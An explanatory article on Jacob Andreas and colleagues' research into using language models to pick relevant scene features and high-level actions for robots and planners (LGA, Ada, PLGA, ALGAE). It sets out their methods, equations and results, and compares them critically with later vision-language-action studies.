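# Jacob Andreas on language-guided state and action abstractions for robots and planners

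## Why do robots and planners need abstractions, and why look for them in language?

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies natural language processing and the use of language to improve other kinds of machine learning. He co-wrote two papers for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that use a language model (LM), a model trained on large amounts of text, to decide how a machine should represent a task. In the paper on language-guided abstraction (LGA), an LM selects the features of a scene that matter, and a robot that learns from demonstrations receives only those features. A feature is any describable property of a scene or movement, such as an object's type, its colour or its distance from the robot. In the paper on Action Domain Acquisition (Ada), an LM proposes high-level actions, and the system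 keeps the ones that work when a planner uses them.

Andi Peng, then a graduate student at MIT, led LGA. Lionel Wong, Jiayuan Mao and Pratyusha Sharma share first authorship of Ada. Andreas was a senior author on both papers, with Julie Shah on LGA and Joshua Tenenbaum on Ada, according to MIT News' *Natural language boosts LLM performance in coding, planning, and robotics*.

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) begins with a single demonstration in which Spot, a four-legged robot with a gripper, picks up an orange and brings it to a person. The task being demonstrated could be grabbing an object, grabbing an orange, or giving an orange to someone. A robot that infers the wrong task will do fine until somebody swaps the orange for an apple or leaves a drill next to it on the table.

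The robot lacks a state abstraction, which is a simplified description of a situation that keeps the features a task needs and drops the others. If the task is to fetch fruit from a kitchen table, a good state abstraction might keep the orange and its location but drop the brush beside it and the pattern of the tablecloth. An action abstraction is a high-level action, such as "heat the egg", that simplifies the robot's choices by standing for a sequence of small movements: open the microwave, put the egg in, close the door, switch it on.

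### Copying a demonstration

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration supplies pairs of an observation $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\psi$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

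$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(s) - a\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The loss is the squared distance between the action the policy $\pi_\psi$ chooses for an observation and the expert's action, averaged over the data set $D$. Each action is a list of numbers, such as a position and a rotation for the gripper, so the distance can be computed. A loss of zero means the policy copies the expert's actions in the data exactly.

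A policy can copy every demonstration perfectly and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose the orange is at the left end of the table in every demonstration. A policy that reaches for the orange and a policy that reaches for whatever is on the left produce the same actions on all the training data, so they have the same loss. "On the left" is then a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right action in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. More demonstrations with the orange elsewhere would distinguish the two policies, but someone has to record them and anticipate every such coincidence, including the orange's position and the tablecloth.

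Telling the robot what the task is helps only to a limited extent. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning does this by giving the policy an instruction $\ell$ along with the observation, so that $\pi_\psi(s)$ becomes $\pi_\psi(s, \ell)$, and the loss is otherwise unchanged. If every training example has the same instruction, the instruction adds no information. If the instructions vary, the policy has to learn what the words refer to while also learning to see and move, and at test time it may receive a phrase like "bring me a fruit" that was not in its training data. Peng and colleagues point out that robustness to both unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar phrases requires a great deal of task-specific data.

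A state abstraction limits the policy's input. If it removes the tablecloth, the policy can't depend on the tablecloth. The policy still needs the demonstration to learn things that are awkward to put into words, such as how fast to move. The risk is that the abstraction drops a feature the task needs, which no number of demonstrations can restore.

### Planning in two levels

Unlike a cloned policy, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so it needs to know what each action does. *Learning Adaptive Planning Representations with Natural Language Guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023), the Ada paper, uses a notation that goes back to the early 1970s. Predicates are true-or-false statements about objects. For example, a red box on a table becomes *red(A)*, *box(A)*, *table(B)*, *on(A, B)*. An operator defines a high-level action symbolically by stating what must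 be true before it and what it makes true. To heat an object, the robot must be at the microwave and holding the object; afterwards, the object is hot.

Given the goal of a hot egg on the table, the planner first searches only over operators for a sequence in which each step creates the conditions later steps require: pick up the egg, heat it, put it on the table. Then, for each operator in turn, a low-level controller or a short search finds the movements that produce the operator's specified effect.

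High-level actions can greatly shrink the search for a plan. In ALFRED, a simulated household used to test such systems, the reference solutions contain 5 to 10 high-level actions but about 50 low-level ones. If a planner had ten options at every step, there would be $10^{50}$ sequences of 50 low-level actions but only $10^7$ sequences of seven high-level ones. Real planners prune heavily, so these figures exaggerate the work, but high-level actions still reduce it.

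All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the right operators. The search is long again if they are too fine, and no controller can carry them out if they are too coarse. Wong and colleagues call choosing useful abstract actions the central bottleneck in hierarchical planning, and note that most leading systems still relied on experts to write them by hand for each new domain. State abstractions had the same problem, since engineers specified them by hand or derived them from laborious labelling.

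### How people simplify

People seem to manage without an engineer. Both ICLR papers cite Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study that *Nature* published in 2022. It begins with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map so detailed that it is as large as the country, and therefore useless. Ho and colleagues propose that a person planning a task first picks a "construal", a subset of the task's cause-and-effect relationships, and plans as if nothing else existed. The value of a construal $c$ is

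$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the resulting plan turns out in the real task and $|c|$ is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind. Someone who plans to drag a coffee table across the room and leaves the couch out of the construal has a simple plan, and falls over the couch.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted the ratings. In a harder test, which used obstacles that lay far from the best route but mattered a lot for choosing it, 78 people had to recall which of two obstacles had been in the maze. Ho and colleagues fitted the construal model to the answers along with ten rival predictors, including some based on visual cues and on standard search methods. Removing the construal model worsened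 the fit the most.

This is good evidence that people simplify according to what a plan needs, but the participants were looking at mazes, so it isn't evidence that people use language to do it. Ho and colleagues also left open how people find a good construal. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build one as they go, by simulating a little, looking where the simulation is heading, and adding the objects they find there. That account doesn't involve language either, so looking for these simplifications in text needs a separate argument.

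### The argument from text

Andreas has made that argument for a decade. A research summary from his time as a doctoral student at Berkeley, Facebook Research's *Jacob Andreas* (2016), describes people as using language to "build abstractions out of the primitive elements of sensation and motion". The reasoning is clearest in *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017). It is easy to tell someone "left of the circle" but hard to tell them "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", and this difference reveals something about which distinctions people find useful. On this view, a vocabulary is already a filter because it developed as many people needed to refer to some things and not others.

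Language is also a practical place to look for abstractions, because text is plentiful and covers most of human life, while robot demonstrations and labelled images are scarce. Text includes facts that nobody would think to programme, such as that plates are in kitchens and dining rooms, or that one breaks eggs before whisking them. In the slides of a 2023 keynote, *Toward Natural Language Supervision*, Andreas describes text corpora as "priors on plausible plans", meaning that they give a learner expectations to start from. On one slide, BERT, an early LM, fills in blanks, predicting that a carrot is chopped with a knife, that plates are in the dining room, and that a dropped glass will "explode".

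In a 2023 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Andreas said that people use language in a setting full of objects they can point to, and that the LMs of the time typically had no access to that setting. An LM may correctly predict that the fruit is usually what matters when someone asks for fruit, even if it has no information about the particular table or person involved.

### From named subtasks to common-sense priors

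The idea developed over a series of joint papers, and the early ones relied much less on language. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave a learner only the names of subtasks. In their crafting game, "make planks" and "make sticks" both start with "get wood". The learner had no definition of "get wood" and only used the same sub-policy wherever that name appeared. This was enough to learn tasks of four or five stages, in which an agent acting at random would almost never have reached the reward. Any other label would have worked as well as "get wood", so the result is better evidence that shared structure helps than that language does. Andreas, Klein and Levine did anticipate a successor that would learn from natural language hints.

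*Learning with Latent Language* used the content of descriptions to learn visual concepts. Given four example images of a concept, the system generated candidate descriptions and kept the one that fitted the examples best. It classified 70% of test images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The best score among the alternatives was 64%, reached by a system that had trained on the same descriptions but did not search among them. The gain came from restricting the hypotheses to things a person might say.

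Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, applied this to code. Their system builds a library of reusable functions from programs it has already written, such as programs that draw shapes. A method that only tries to make the programs shorter may extract "polygon with sides of length 3", which is compact but not very useful. Descriptions such as "large six gon" and "small nine gon" favour a function that matches the word "gon" and takes the size separately. In results Andreas showed in his keynote, language helped much more when the descriptions were synthetic than when people wrote them: the best run solved 98% of new drawing tasks with synthetic descriptions, 59% with human ones, and 50% with no language.

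*LILO*, a third ICLR 2024 paper from the group, was led by Gabriel Grand. It has an LM write programs, extracts the fragments that recur, and has the LM name them. For example, a pattern matching a, e, i, o or u becomes *vowel_regex*. The names help the LM as well as the reader, since Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) report that the LM got worse at solving tasks when the fragments were labeled only with numbers.

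*Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) describes an algorithm that trains household robots on recordings of whole tasks, only a tenth of which have written instructions. The algorithm cuts each recording into segments, guesses a short instruction for each segment that lacks one, retrains the policy on the result, and repeats. According to figures in Andreas's keynote, a network that maps goals straight to actions completed none of the tasks. On individual subtasks, excluding navigation, the new method succeeded 56% of the time with a tenth of the instructions and 58% with all of them. Without earlier training on general text, the rate was 42%. Training on general text therefore raised the success rate more than adding the other nine tenths of the instructions did.

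The last step before LGA and Ada was to take common-sense knowledge directly from an LM. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LaMPP*, use the LM, in their case GPT-3, as one term in Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is a set of labels for the objects in it. A vision model supplies $p(x \mid y)$, how well the labels fit the pixels. The LM supplies $p(y)$, how plausible the labels are together, by scoring statements such as "a bathroom has a shower curtain". The vision model alone almost always mistook shower curtains for window curtains. Adding the LM raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by about 19 points for shower curtains, but raised the average over 37 kinds of object only from 47.8 to 48.3.

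Li and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the LM received the vision model's labels and chose the final ones. This fixed the shower curtain labels too, but it introduced so many other errors that the average fell to 37.5. The LM's knowledge was useful as long as another part of the system could override it. Ada allows for this by discarding proposed actions that fail when it tries to carry them out. Standard LGA has no such check, so the policy never receives anything the LM leaves out.

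## How does LGA choose what a robot sees, and does it help?

LGA places the LM between the camera and the policy. Peng and colleagues define a state abstraction function $\hat f$ that takes an observation $s$ and an instruction $\ell$ and returns a simplified observation $\hat s$. It has three steps:

$$s \;\to\; \phi \;\to\; \hat\phi \;\to\; \hat s$$

Textualization turns the observation into $\phi$, a list of features described in words. In feature abstraction, the LM keeps $\hat\phi$, the part of the list that matters for the instruction. Instantiation turns $\hat\phi$ back into an image that shows only those features.

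Suppose someone tells Spot, "bring me a fruit". A segmentation model divides the camera image into objects and a captioning model names them. In Peng and colleagues' example, this gives a list of names and pixel positions that includes water at (216, 307), an orange at (404, 296), and a drill at (173, 155). The LM receives the list along with the instruction and keeps the orange. LGA then finds the orange's pixels and blanks out the others, so the policy receives an image showing only the orange.

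### One question per feature

The simulated experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the LM. The prompt describes a robot arm that is learning to follow a command, and lists all 29 object types and 81 colours and textures in the simulator. It then gives the command and a single candidate, such as "bowl", followed by the question of whether the target object could be of that type in a scene with only some of the listed objects. GPT-4 reasons step by step, then answers yes or no. Each command takes 110 questions, one for each candidate. For "a letter from the word 'letter'", GPT-4 accepted E, R and T in any colour.

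The prompt doesn't include the scene, so GPT-4 has to give one set of answers for every scene. This limits what an abstraction can express. Because GPT-4 judges types and colours separately, any accepted type is accepted with any accepted colour, so the abstraction for "a red heart or a blue star" would also include blue hearts. Comparisons are also a problem. In the user study, one command referred to whichever letter comes earliest in the alphabet, which depends on the other letters on the table. The mask would show several letters, and the policy would have to learn alphabetical order from the demonstrations.

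An image editor makes the mask by setting the pixels of matching objects to one and all others to zero. The mask keeps an object's position and outline but loses its colour. When the task is to sweep a block past a pan, both objects are relevant, so the mask sets both to one and the policy has to tell them apart by shape. Peng and colleagues suggest trying a graded map that could mark areas to avoid.

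### Training without the instruction

The LGA loss is the behavioural cloning loss with a different input:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LGA} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,\ell)\sim D}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(\hat f(s,\ell)) - a\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The instruction $\ell$ appears only inside $\hat f$, where it helps determine the mask. The policy then acts on the mask alone. If an orange is the only fruit on the table, "bring me an orange" and "bring me a fruit" produce the same mask and therefore the same action, even if the word "fruit" never appeared in training.

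LGA loses any part of the instruction that doesn't change the mask, such as "slowly" in "bring me the orange slowly". Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\psi$ but not $\hat f$, so demonstrations can't correct a bad feature list.

### Tests in simulation

Peng and colleagues tested LGA in VIMA, a simulated tabletop with a robot arm and an overhead camera. The arm had to put an object on a pallet, rotate an object by a set angle, or sweep an object past an obstacle. The 13 commands ranged from "red heart" to "a consonant with a warm colour". A program with access to the correct answers supplied the demonstrations. Objects could appear in any of four positions. For each command, the researchers trained a policy from scratch on 10 to 50 demonstrations and tested it on 20 scenes. The first three authors wrote a "true" list of acceptable objects and colours for each command and drew the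 test scenes from it.

They compared LGA with three baselines, with a version in which a person edits GPT-4's list, and with two ablations that each change one part of LGA.

| Method | What the policy receives | Who selects the features |
|---|---|---|
| LGA | Mask | GPT-4 |
| LGA-HILL | Mask | GPT-4, then a person |
| Human (baseline) | Mask | A person |
| GCBC-DART (baseline) | Image and instruction; noisy copies of the demonstrations | Nobody |
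| GCBC-SEG (baseline) | Image and a segmentation of the scene | Nobody |
| LGA-S (ablation) | Image and mask | GPT-4 |
| LGA-L (ablation) | Kept features as text | GPT-4 |

GCBC stands for goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. DART makes a policy less fragile by adding noise to the demonstrations, here with five noisy copies of each.

The three methods that selected features did better than both GCBC baselines at every number of demonstrations, and LGA did about as well as LGA-HILL. Peng and colleagues present the success rates as curves rather than numbers. GCBC-SEG is the most informative baseline because it had the segmentation and still did worse, so locating the objects wasn't enough without identifying which ones mattered.

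The masks may not account for the whole gap, though. Peng and colleagues also used each feature list to generate the training scenes, so only objects that GPT-4 accepted could be targets in the demonstrations. A good list therefore simplified the input and also produced relevant training examples. They don't explain how they chose the training scenes for the GCBC baselines, which makes it hard to tell how much the masks contributed.

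Peng and colleagues also describe LGA's abstractions as similar to those that people designed. Their evidence is that the resulting policies performed about equally well. They didn't report how many features the two kinds of abstraction shared, and different abstractions can produce equally good policies if the objects they differ on rarely appear in the test scenes.

### How much time it saves

To measure human effort, Peng and colleagues recruited 18 people from the greater MIT community and paid each $30. The participants saw the commands one by one and specified which object types and colours the target could have. In the Human condition, they typed the lists themselves and could copy from the full set of names. In the LGA-HILL condition, the file already contained GPT-4's answers, which participants could change or leave alone. Half of the participants started with each condition. The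 LGA methods took significantly less user time than manual specification (p < 0.001 in paired t-tests for all tasks).

The earlier workshop version by Peng and colleagues reported the same result with 14 people, none of whom had worked with machine learning or held a degree in science or engineering. LGA does save time, but some of the saving comes from avoiding clerical work. Any colour of heart satisfies "Bring me the heart", and a participant who started from nothing had to enter 81 names in the file to say so. A button for "any colour" would have saved some of the same time without an LM.

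### Changed scenes and unfamiliar commands

The next experiments tested whether the masks protect a policy from spurious correlations. Peng and colleagues trained policies on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then tested them in scenes where the target had a colour missing from the training data or the table had an extra distractor on it. In the workshop version, for example, the hearts were red, green or blue in training and yellow, tiger-striped or rainbow-coloured in the test. LGA and LGA-S did better than GCBC-DART. LGA-L did worse than the versions with a mask, probably because a list containing the word "heart" doesn't show where the heart is.

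The simulator supplied perfect segmentation and correct object names, so part of this success follows from the design. If GPT-4's list is right, a yellow heart has the same mask as a red one, and an extra distractor disappears from the mask. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether that list is right. It also used only 20 scenes per task, so a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

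LGA-S did well even though it received the original image, including everything that could mislead it. In the workshop version, all of LGA received the original image. Peng and colleagues called this the more conservative choice because the mask might leave something out. In the main text of the ICLR paper, standard LGA no longer receives the image, but in the appendix Peng and colleagues still describe a network that takes both the image and the mask. It is therefore unclear how cleanly the experiments separate LGA from LGA-S.

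To test ambiguous instructions, Peng and colleagues trained policies on several commands at once. Each training scene contained one of the possible targets, such as a tomato or an apple. Test scenes contained both, and the policy received either a familiar command or a new one, "bring me a fruit". The versions of LGA with a mask again did better than GCBC-DART. A tomato and an apple could both count as fruit, so this example doesn't show very clearly what the LM had to resolve. The workshop version has a better example, in which a policy trained on commands for a bowl and a star had to respond to "something I can find in a typical kitchen" with both objects on the table. GPT-4 can rule out the star, and the policy then receives the outline of a bowl, which it learned to handle in training.

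### The Spot trials

LGA also ran on a real robot, Spot, without the simulator. An operator guided the robot through each of two tasks once: bringing a piece of fruit to a person and putting a drink in a recycling bin. LGA used only the front camera of the robot's six. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, found the objects, and a captioning model named them. Peng and colleagues then changed the scene, for instance by replacing a soda can with a water bottle and adding distractors such as brushes and drills.

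The policies reportedly completed both tasks consistently, but the paper gives no success rate, number of trials or comparison with another method. Most of the failures came from captioning, when the system found an object but couldn't describe it well enough for the LM to select it.

The policy also had relatively little to learn. It predicted the whole sequence of high-level actions (grasp at a point, move, drop, walk to a location) from the first image. Mainly the grasp point changed between the demonstration and the test, and the mask shows that point almost directly. The trials are good evidence that the three steps can run on real camera images, but weaker evidence of how reliable they are.

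Peng and colleagues acknowledge that LGA needs features that a system can segment and put into words, which may exclude relative position. Spot's feature list contained pixel coordinates, so an LM could perhaps work out which cup is on the left, but they didn't test this rigorously. They also assume that everything relevant is visible in a single scene. This leaves out features such as how close the arm comes to someone's face during a movement, which isn't a property of any one object in the picture.

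### Do larger robot models still need masks?

The policies in these experiments were small and trained from scratch. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are much larger networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements directly. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings from many robots. If a policy learned what to ignore from that much data, it would not need a separate mask.

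It hasn't done so reliably. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues trace such errors to the way the collection was put together. It combines many separate data sets, each with its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks, so the background often gives away the task. For two equally large data sets that have nothing in common, they derive

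$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $u$ is something relevant, such as the instruction, and $v$ is something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. $\bar I$ measures how much one reveals about the other, from 0 to 1, and $C$ adds up how much $u$ and $v$ vary within each data set, in bits. If each data set has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1, which means that the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each data set has one task and four equally common viewpoints, $C$ is 4 and $\bar I$ falls to 0.5. Adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't change $\bar I$.

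They also fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on two real tasks filmed from different viewpoints. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded 20% of the time, and 75% after they added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran a similar test in simulation with newer models. When they swapped the two viewpoints and these were far apart, $\pi_0$ attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of trials and never completed the instructed one. Its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$, followed the viewpoint every time. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of trials. Starting from a stronger vision-language model didn't solve the problem. When they built a version of SmolVLA on the one with the best average benchmark score among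 those they tested, it often followed the viewpoint.

These experiments deliberately tie an irrelevant cue to the task, so they don't show how often VLA models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Models still have plenty of room to improve on broader tests. A training method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reached 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the visual conditions. That was 11.4 points higher than the strongest method it was compared with.

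Some methods reduce the problem without naming any features. Gerigk and colleagues add a classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual input, and train the visual part of the network to make this difficult, so that the instruction indicates the task more reliably than the visual input does. This cut the rate at which $\pi_0$ followed the viewpoint from 99% to zero and raised its success rate from 0% to 48%. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the method worked in two of three training runs.

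Explicit masks can help too, especially when the distractors resemble the target. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) erase distractors from the image and fill the gaps with plausible background before $\pi_0$ receives it. With 18 confusable objects around a spoon, success rose from 43.0% to 77.5%. It was only 56.5% when they filled the gaps with an average colour, so how a system hides objects matters as well as which ones it hides. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, the method consistently did worse than leaving the clutter in. Song and colleagues suggest that some clutter helps the model because its training scenes were also full of objects, and that the filled-in background sometimes distorted the scene.

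Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025), in *PEEK*, train a vision-language model to mark the relevant parts of an image and draw a path for the gripper. This made $\pi_0$ and a small policy 2 to 3.5 times as successful in real-world tests, although some of the improvement came from the path. The training labels are based on movement rather than common sense, and count whatever moves substantially during a recording as relevant. They would leave out a pan that the robot has to avoid, whereas an LM can include the pan because the instruction mentions it.

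Newer systems can also avoid LGA's captioning problem. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), the system numbers each segmented region of the image, and a vision-language model selects the relevant numbers. This method doesn't need captions but still depends on clean object outlines, and *MaskWAM* (2026) describes automatic mask extraction in real clutter as "non-trivial".

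The closest recent relative of LGA is the system in *ResCue* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2026). An LM extracts a description of the target from the instruction, a segmentation model turns the description into a mask, and a policy learns from 50 or 100 demonstrations per task. Across 15 simulated tasks, the system succeeded 56.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the same kind of policy without the mask and 40.7% for $\pi_0$ fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. On three real tasks it reached 60.0%, against 31.7% for $\pi_0$. So a mask can still help more than large-scale training, at least when there are few demonstrations.

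Unlike standard LGA, this system keeps the full image and adds the mask's information to it early in the network. When Tang and colleagues instead processed the image and the mask separately and joined them only at the end, much as LGA-S does, success was 34.4%, barely better than with no mask.

They also changed the masks after training. The policy succeeded 46.9% of the time without any mask, but only 24.6% of the time with a mask of the wrong object. It could still succeed without a mask because it could use the image, which a policy that receives only the mask doesn't have.

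## Can a language model tell which features matter to a person?

The appendix to the LGA paper lets readers compare GPT-4's choices with people's. It contains Peng and colleagues' "true" lists and the user-study forms, which show GPT-4's answers. The lists are the same for commands such as "bring me the heart" and "bring me something I can find in a typical kitchen". They differ for three other commands, each time for a different reason.

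The simulator uses the letters A, E, G, M, R, T and V. When the command was to bring a consonant with a warm colour, GPT-4 accepted all five consonants. The paper's list leaves out T, which looks like an oversight. The test scenes came from that list, so T was never the target and correctly including it did not improve GPT-4's results.

GPT-4 made the mistake when the command was to bring a vowel with multiple colours. It accepted plain yellow, dark yellow and dark green. It also accepted a yellow swirl but rejected a red one. GPT-4 answered a separate question about each colour, so nothing kept its answers consistent. The command itself wasn't entirely clear, though. The participants' forms included a rule that white is not a colour, which was missing from the command in GPT-4's prompt.

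The authors accepted a bowl, a container and a pan as things to drink water out of, while GPT-4 accepted only the bowl and the container. A pan can hold water, but few people drink from one, so the answer depends on whether the command covers any object that could be used or only those people usually use. If the test scenes used the three objects equally often, the target was a pan in a third of them, and LGA's mask hid it.

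Anyone can correct the missing T and the plain yellow, but only the person who gave the command can say whether the pan matters. LGA's tests use a single list from three researchers as the correct answer. They therefore count GPT-4 as wrong whenever it differs from that list, even if the researchers made a mistake or another person would have agreed with GPT-4.

### When the instruction leaves something out

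The problem is harder when a person cares about something but doesn't mention it. Suppose someone wants Spot to throw away a can and stay away from electronics, but only says "throw away the can". Nothing in the instruction suggests that a drill on the floor matters, so the mask hides it.

The demonstrations now seem inconsistent. In one, the robot walks straight to the bin, and in another it walks around the drill, but the policy receives the same mask both times. If the two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally common, the policy minimizes squared loss by choosing their average, $(a_1 + a_2)/2$, which may well lead the robot into the drill.

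*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called PLGA. Andreas is not an author, though the authors thank him for feedback. PLGA adds the person's hidden preference, $\theta$, as a third input to the abstraction function, so $\hat f(s, \ell)$ becomes $\hat f(s, \ell, \theta)$. Two people can then give the same instruction in the same room and get different masks.

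### Guessing a preference from a change in behaviour

PLGA finds $\theta$ by looking for the kind of contradiction that the drill produces. It takes pairs of demonstrations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, which start from scenes $s$ and $s'$, and checks two conditions:

$$\lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert_2^2 > \kappa \quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(s,\ell) = \hat f(s',\ell)$$

The first condition is that the person behaved differently in the two scenes, by more than a threshold $\kappa$ (0.2 in the experiments). The second is that LGA's abstraction is the same for both scenes. If both conditions hold, something outside the abstraction probably explains the difference.

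PLGA then prompts GPT-4 with what the two scenes share, how they differ, and the fact that the user moved differently in them. GPT-4 lists preferences that could explain this and assigns each a probability. For the drill, one might be "avoid electronics". PLGA measures how spread out the probabilities are by their entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, and four equally likely preferences give 1.39. PLGA uses the most likely preference if the entropy is below a threshold of 1.0, and the robot asks the user if it is above. Either way, PLGA adds the preference to the prompt that selects features.

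Peng and colleagues first tested this without human participants, on nine simulated tasks. Each task had a preference that the instruction didn't mention, such as picking up only ripe tomatoes, not putting things on electronics, or keeping away from a hot stove while sweeping. A program supplied 20 demonstrations per task, half with the relevant feature in the scene and half without. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and goal-conditioned cloning, but the difference was statistically significant in only four tasks. Each test used just five scenes, so the other five tasks may have had too few trials to show one.

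These preferences were also easy to guess, since almost everyone avoids a hot stove. Because a program moved the arm, a difference between two demonstrations usually reflected a preference. People's movements vary for many other reasons, so PLGA could wrongly infer a preference from a clumsy detour.

A study with 12 people tested preferences that GPT-4 could not be expected to know, such as a favourite food or a preferred dish. The entropy was higher for these tasks than for the generic ones, although Peng and colleagues used the same comparison to choose the threshold. Participants found that stating a preference in words took less effort and was less demanding and frustrating than editing a list of features, but they saw no significant difference in how well the two approaches performed.

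Policies that used the participants' stated preferences did significantly better than LGA, judged against the feature lists that the same people had written. LGA, which ignores personal preferences, was the strongest of the other methods. These included a version of PLGA where GPT-4 guessed the preference, so guessing was no better than ignoring it.

The researchers also tried PLGA on Spot. In the demonstrations, the robot walked around a drill but walked straight ahead when there was a shirt on the floor. In the test, it avoided a laptop, an object it had not encountered in training. This is the desired behavior if the preference is "avoid electronics", but "avoid hard objects" fits all three objects equally well. A test with a metal water bottle on the floor would have distinguished the two preferences.

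### Adding one feature at a time

PLGA tells GPT-4 that the person's behaviour changed, but not how. It also runs only once. ALGAE, short for Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations, removes both limits. Andreas is an author of this one: Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, combine an LM with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, so that a robot can choose the behaviour with the highest score. Here it is a weighted sum:

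$$R_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top \phi(\tau) = \theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + \theta_p\phi_p(\tau)$$

Each $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of one feature, added up over a movement $\tau$, and $\theta_i$ says how much that feature counts and in which direction. (In PLGA, $\theta$ stood for a preference in words. Here it is a list of numbers.) To fit the weights, ALGAE assumes that people usually choose high-scoring movements but sometimes make mistakes:

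$$p(\tau \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\theta^\top\phi(\tau)\right)$$

ALGAE finds the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The weights can only be as good as the features, and ALGAE starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal.

In one task, a simulated arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. In the demonstration, the arm goes around the laptop. A reward that contains only the distance to the goal favours the direct route, which passes over the laptop. ALGAE gives the LM, GPT-4o, both movements and a description of the scene, and asks for one feature that explains what the demonstration did better. A good answer is the horizontal distance between the gripper and the laptop. The LM then writes code to compute the feature, and ALGAE adds it to the list of features and refits the weights.

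With invented numbers, suppose the weight on distance to the goal is −1 and the weight on distance to the laptop is 0.5.

| Route | Total distance to goal | Total distance to laptop | Score with the first feature | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 4 | −10 | −8 |
| Around the laptop | 11 | 8 | −11 | −7 |

The new feature reverses the order. It also works in other scenes because the code looks up where the laptop is. ALGAE compares the new best movement with a demonstration and repeats the process if they still differ.

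When Peng and colleagues changed the goal's location, ALGAE scored 0.90 on the laptop task, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible movement to 1 for the best. An LM that listed features from the task description alone scored 0.53, with weights still learned from demonstrations. An LM that chose both features and weights scored 0.63. Both alternatives tended to include many irrelevant features, which the few demonstrations could not rule out. On the real Spot robot, for example, the LM that chose both features and weights included the robot's position relative to every object in the room. ALGAE's lead was larger on Spot than in simulation.

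ALGAE did less well when the cup had to stay away from a person, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.67 for the LM that chose both features and weights. Both scored 0.53 when the person was in a new place. The comparison with a demonstration evidently helps more for some features than others, though each score comes from only five test scenes and three training runs.

The prompt also narrowed the choice by listing just two objects, the laptop and the human, and describing the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping. Finding the missing feature would be harder in a room with fifty objects.

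According to Peng and colleagues, ALGAE can recognise that features are missing, then extract and define them "without any human input". In the simulations, the first part of this depends on the answer key. ALGAE stops when

$$\lVert \phi^*(\tau_R) - \phi^*(\tau_H) \rVert < \epsilon$$

where $\tau_R$ is the robot's best movement, $\tau_H$ is a demonstration and $\phi^*$ is the list of true features. A robot in somebody's kitchen doesn't have $\phi^*$. It would not know whether a remaining difference in height, say, was a preference or an accident. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person could judge the behaviour instead. The experiments do support the second part: once the system knows that something is missing, the LM can often say what it is and write the code.

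The ALGAE paper also notes that the method works only when the LM's expectations agree with what the person wants. The demonstration can show that the robot's behaviour is wrong, but the explanation still comes from the LM. If someone keeps the cup away from the laptop because its fan is noisy, the LM would still find the right feature, even if it assumed a different reason. But it might not find the right feature for someone with a rule about the left half of the table.

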